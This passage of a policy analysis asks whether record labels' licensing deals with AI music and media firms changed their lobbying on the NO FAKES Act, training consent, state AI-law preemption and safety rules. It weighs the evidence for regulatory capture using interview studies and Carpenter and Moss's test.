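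Companies can support the same bill without owning any part of each other. OpenAI endorsed this one in 2024, before its deal with Disney, so the deal does not explain that endorsement. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, was in Washington to promote the bill in April 2025, seven months before Warner settled with either song generator. Disney and OpenAI both appear on the Recording Academy's 2026 list of supporters for the updated bill, although OpenAI had ended their deal that March.

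Large AI developers and record labels may still share a commercial interest in the bill. A large developer can afford filters that recognise famous voices, and the bill would force its smaller competitors to deal with imitations of those voices too. A right in voices would give a label something else to license, provided its artists agree.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. On 30 September its sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, saying it might cover satire and other protected speech, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had voted for the bill in committee. It has not become law.

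### Consent for training

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress leave the courts to decide whether training AI on copyrighted material is legal, though it believes that it is. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate as a group with AI firms without breaking competition law. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a brief in September supporting OpenAI's fair use defence.

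The film studios responded politely. In the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement on White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), chief executive Charles Rivkin welcomed the recommendations and praised the administration for acknowledging that people disagree about unauthorised training. He issued the statement four days before OpenAI ended its deal with Disney, so a suspicious reader could attribute its tone to the deal. But the Copyright Alliance (2026), whose members include individual creators as well as big companies, was equally pleased with parts of the document. Trade groups usually thank an administration they still hope to persuade, so the polite tone is weak evidence that the deal influenced the studios.

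Blackburn's competing proposal would declare that unauthorised training is not fair use, according to the Recording Academy. It was a discussion draft in March, and Congress has passed no similar law. The RIAA had not asked for such a law in 2025, because it expected the courts to reach that result under existing law. That confidence may look misplaced after the Justice Department's brief and two years of conflicting rulings.

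Owning shares in an AI firm is unlikely to make a record label favour a copyright exception that lets AI firms train on music for free. Suppose such an exception saved an AI firm $30 million a year in fees to a label that owned 2% of it. The label would lose that $30 million and gain at most $600,000 through its shares. It would have to own nearly all of the firm to break even. A label with a licence has an even stronger reason to defend copyright, because the exception would make the licence worthless.

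In Britain, too, a deal between a music label and an AI company does not give them a common position on this kind of copyright rule. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, which musicians and music companies opposed. The government later backed away from the plan. In spring 2026 it intended to gather more evidence before taking further steps, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). A label with a licensed partner would still lose from the original proposal, while the partner might gain because it could stop paying the label.

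### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Human Artistry Campaign, which the RIAA and the music publishers' trade group had founded in 2023, wrote to Senate leaders to oppose it. The Trichordist's *@human_artistry Campaign Letter Opposing AI Safe Harbor Moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) gives its reasons, which included public safety and state proposals against discrimination and bias as well as creators' rights. Songwriters of North America (2025) told senators that state legislation was the only immediate way for many songwriters to fight unauthorised use of their work.

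The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The RIAA (2025) applauded the vote and said that federal and state governments both had a critical role in protecting creators.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, after the first music deals. The RIAA does not appear to have responded with a statement like the one it made in July. This difference is the best candidate for a change in the labels' behaviour, but there are other explanations. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the administration went on to support federal protection for voices and likenesses, which the RIAA badly wanted.

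That suggests a possible bargain in which rights holders get the NO FAKES Act and AI developers get relief from state laws. Raw Story describes a failed attempt in 2026 to combine the two with rules on children's online safety. Nothing public shows that the labels proposed or agreed to this. They would have had a reason to accept such a bargain even without any AI deals, because a federal right in voices would partly replace the state laws they had been defending.

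Congress could also divide the opposition by leaving artists' protections alone. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A state law against voice cloning might well survive such a ban. Record labels would then have less reason to fight the ban, and people worried about AI safety would lose a well-connected ally. The wider dispute was still going on in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

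| Issue | Labels' position before October 2025 | Position since | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act (subpoenas for training records) | RIAA, Universal and Warner in favour | RIAA in favour | Not passed |
| CLEAR Act (notice before a model's release) | Bill did not yet exist | RIAA in favour | Not passed |
| Consent for training | RIAA wanted licences under existing law | Universal, Sony and Warner are suing for the same result | Left to the courts |
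| NO FAKES Act (voices and likenesses) | RIAA and Warner in favour | RIAA and all three majors in favour | Approved in committee; blocked on the Senate floor |
| Federal override of state AI laws | RIAA against | No clear statement | Executive order signed; Congress has passed no override |
| UK exception for AI training | RIAA against such exceptions abroad | No sign of a change | Government still gathering evidence in spring 2026 |

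### The labels rarely asked for safety rules

A deal can stop a label from speaking about AI safety only if the label had something to say about it beforehand. The RIAA, the labels' trade association, had a good opportunity to raise the subject when the US standards agency, NIST, was writing its guide to managing AI risks. In its first comments, the RIAA wanted developers to record which works they used and what licences they had. In its comments on a later draft, it added that developers should license their training material or use works in the public domain.

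In their joint submission of March 2025, the RIAA and its allies cited a survey in which people wary of AI said they would feel better if companies tested it thoroughly. The groups asked for records of training material and labels on AI output, but they did not ask for testing or for companies to report accidents.

They went beyond copyright only in supporting the NO FAKES Act, when they described fake kidnappings in which criminals clone a child's voice, and the use of imitations for sexual blackmail. A right to sue over such imitations would make companies answer for a serious harm unrelated to music royalties, but it would not cover, for example, an AI system that helps someone break into a computer network.

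The labels' deals therefore can't have removed much pressure for safety testing or incident reports, because the labels were hardly applying any. An indirect loss is more realistic. When the Human Artistry Campaign defended state AI laws in 2025, it defended safety laws along with the ones that protect singers. If the labels now care less about defending state laws, safety campaigners will miss their support, even though the labels never shared most of their aims.

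### Contracts or legislation

One reasonable reading of the majors' strategy is that they believe contracts protect artists faster than laws do, though they seldom argue this outright. When Disney and the film studio Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, the RIAA (2025) said there was "a clear path forward through partnerships" and called Midjourney a bad actor. Later events support the argument about speed. Senators first introduced both the TRAIN Act and the NO FAKES Act in 2024, and neither is law. Udio stopped downloads and promised filters as soon as it settled with Universal Music, and Suno replaced its old models less than ten months after settling with Warner.

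But those contracts protect the companies that signed them and, at best, the artists those companies represent. The European Composer and Songwriter Alliance criticised the secrecy of the majors' deals with Udio, Suno and Klay, and asked for songs and recordings to earn equal shares of the money, according to Creative Industries News (2025). The split matters particularly to composers because a company that owns both songs and recordings may be able to shift income towards whichever lets it keep more.

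Independent musicians also can't copy the majors' approach, because no AI firm needs any one of their catalogues. The Protect Working Musicians Act, a bill from May 2026, would let them negotiate as a group with AI developers and streaming services without breaking competition law. *Congresswoman Ross Introduces Legislation to Support Independent Musicians* (Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, 2026) lists the bill's supporters, who include the independent labels' trade group A2IM, the Artist Rights Alliance, several unions and the music publishers' trade group, but not the RIAA or any of the majors. The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, who supports the bill, complained in the same announcement that corporate giants had struck "deals in their own favor".

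The majors can already bargain alone and would gain little from helping smaller competitors bargain together, so their absence doesn't show that their AI deals turned them against the bill. They still work with independents and unions on other matters. In July 2026 the RIAA, A2IM and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA were among the groups that launched common labels for "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" music. These labels are voluntary, however, and don't weaken the majors' position in negotiations with AI firms.

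### What interviews show about capture

The most relevant interview study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), concerns AI developers rather than record labels. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande asked 17 experts on US AI policy what regulatory capture would look like and how AI companies might bring it about. The experts worried most about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others.

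Fifteen of the 17 interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned the social prestige of people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence over the media. News licences could add to that influence over the media.

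These numbers show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much effect it had. Some experts may have seen lobbying firsthand, while others may only have heard about it from colleagues, and people already worried about capture may be more willing to talk to researchers about it. Interviews also can't establish what a law would have contained if the companies had not lobbied. The study predates the music deals, so it isn't evidence that they had any effect, though it can suggest where to look for one.

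Later papers disagree about who is likely to capture regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly and lawmakers depend on dominant companies for expertise. Those companies can promote standards that their rivals struggle to meet. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It warns that a central AI regulator would also attract pressure from other established interests threatened by AI, including media companies.

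Evidence from the music industry gives some support to both. Bria, an AI firm, endorsed the CLEAR Act, whose requirements its unlicensed rivals would find harder to meet. But rights holders, not AI firms, have led the campaign for disclosure, and the largest AI developers have not publicly supported it. Public comments might provide a larger sample. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how regulators get evidence from such comments, and a similar study could compare what companies told officials before and after their deals.

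### Telling capture from ordinary lobbying

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test for capture than some definitions, which include almost any influence by special interests on government. Under their test, someone alleging capture should explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards an industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately worked for that change.

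Rights holders and their AI partners don't yet meet the second condition, because none of the bills they support has become law. The administration's position on training favours AI developers, and the experts in the 2024 study feared this kind of lack of regulation. But officials may honestly believe that training is fair use, as some judges do, or that strict rules would help China. Proving capture would require evidence that companies had changed the officials' position and that the public was worse off as a result.

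For the labels, the most convincing evidence would be a contract, such as a settlement that requires a label to stop supporting a bill or to consult its AI partner before speaking to lawmakers. Emails could show a label and a developer agreeing to drop a disclosure rule in exchange for a royalty. The text of a bill could also be evidence, for instance if it exempted any developer with licences from the largest music companies but left one that had licensed only independent music to bear the full cost.

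Without such documents, researchers could compare companies with different deals. Warner has licensed its music to both Suno and Udio, while Sony has licensed to neither. If Warner stopped supporting training disclosure and Sony began to campaign for it, the deals would be a likely reason, although both companies also own shares in Stability AI. Researchers couldn't detect such a split from the RIAA's endorsements, because the RIAA speaks for all three majors. They would need each company's letters to lawmakers and the dates when it gave or withdrew its support.
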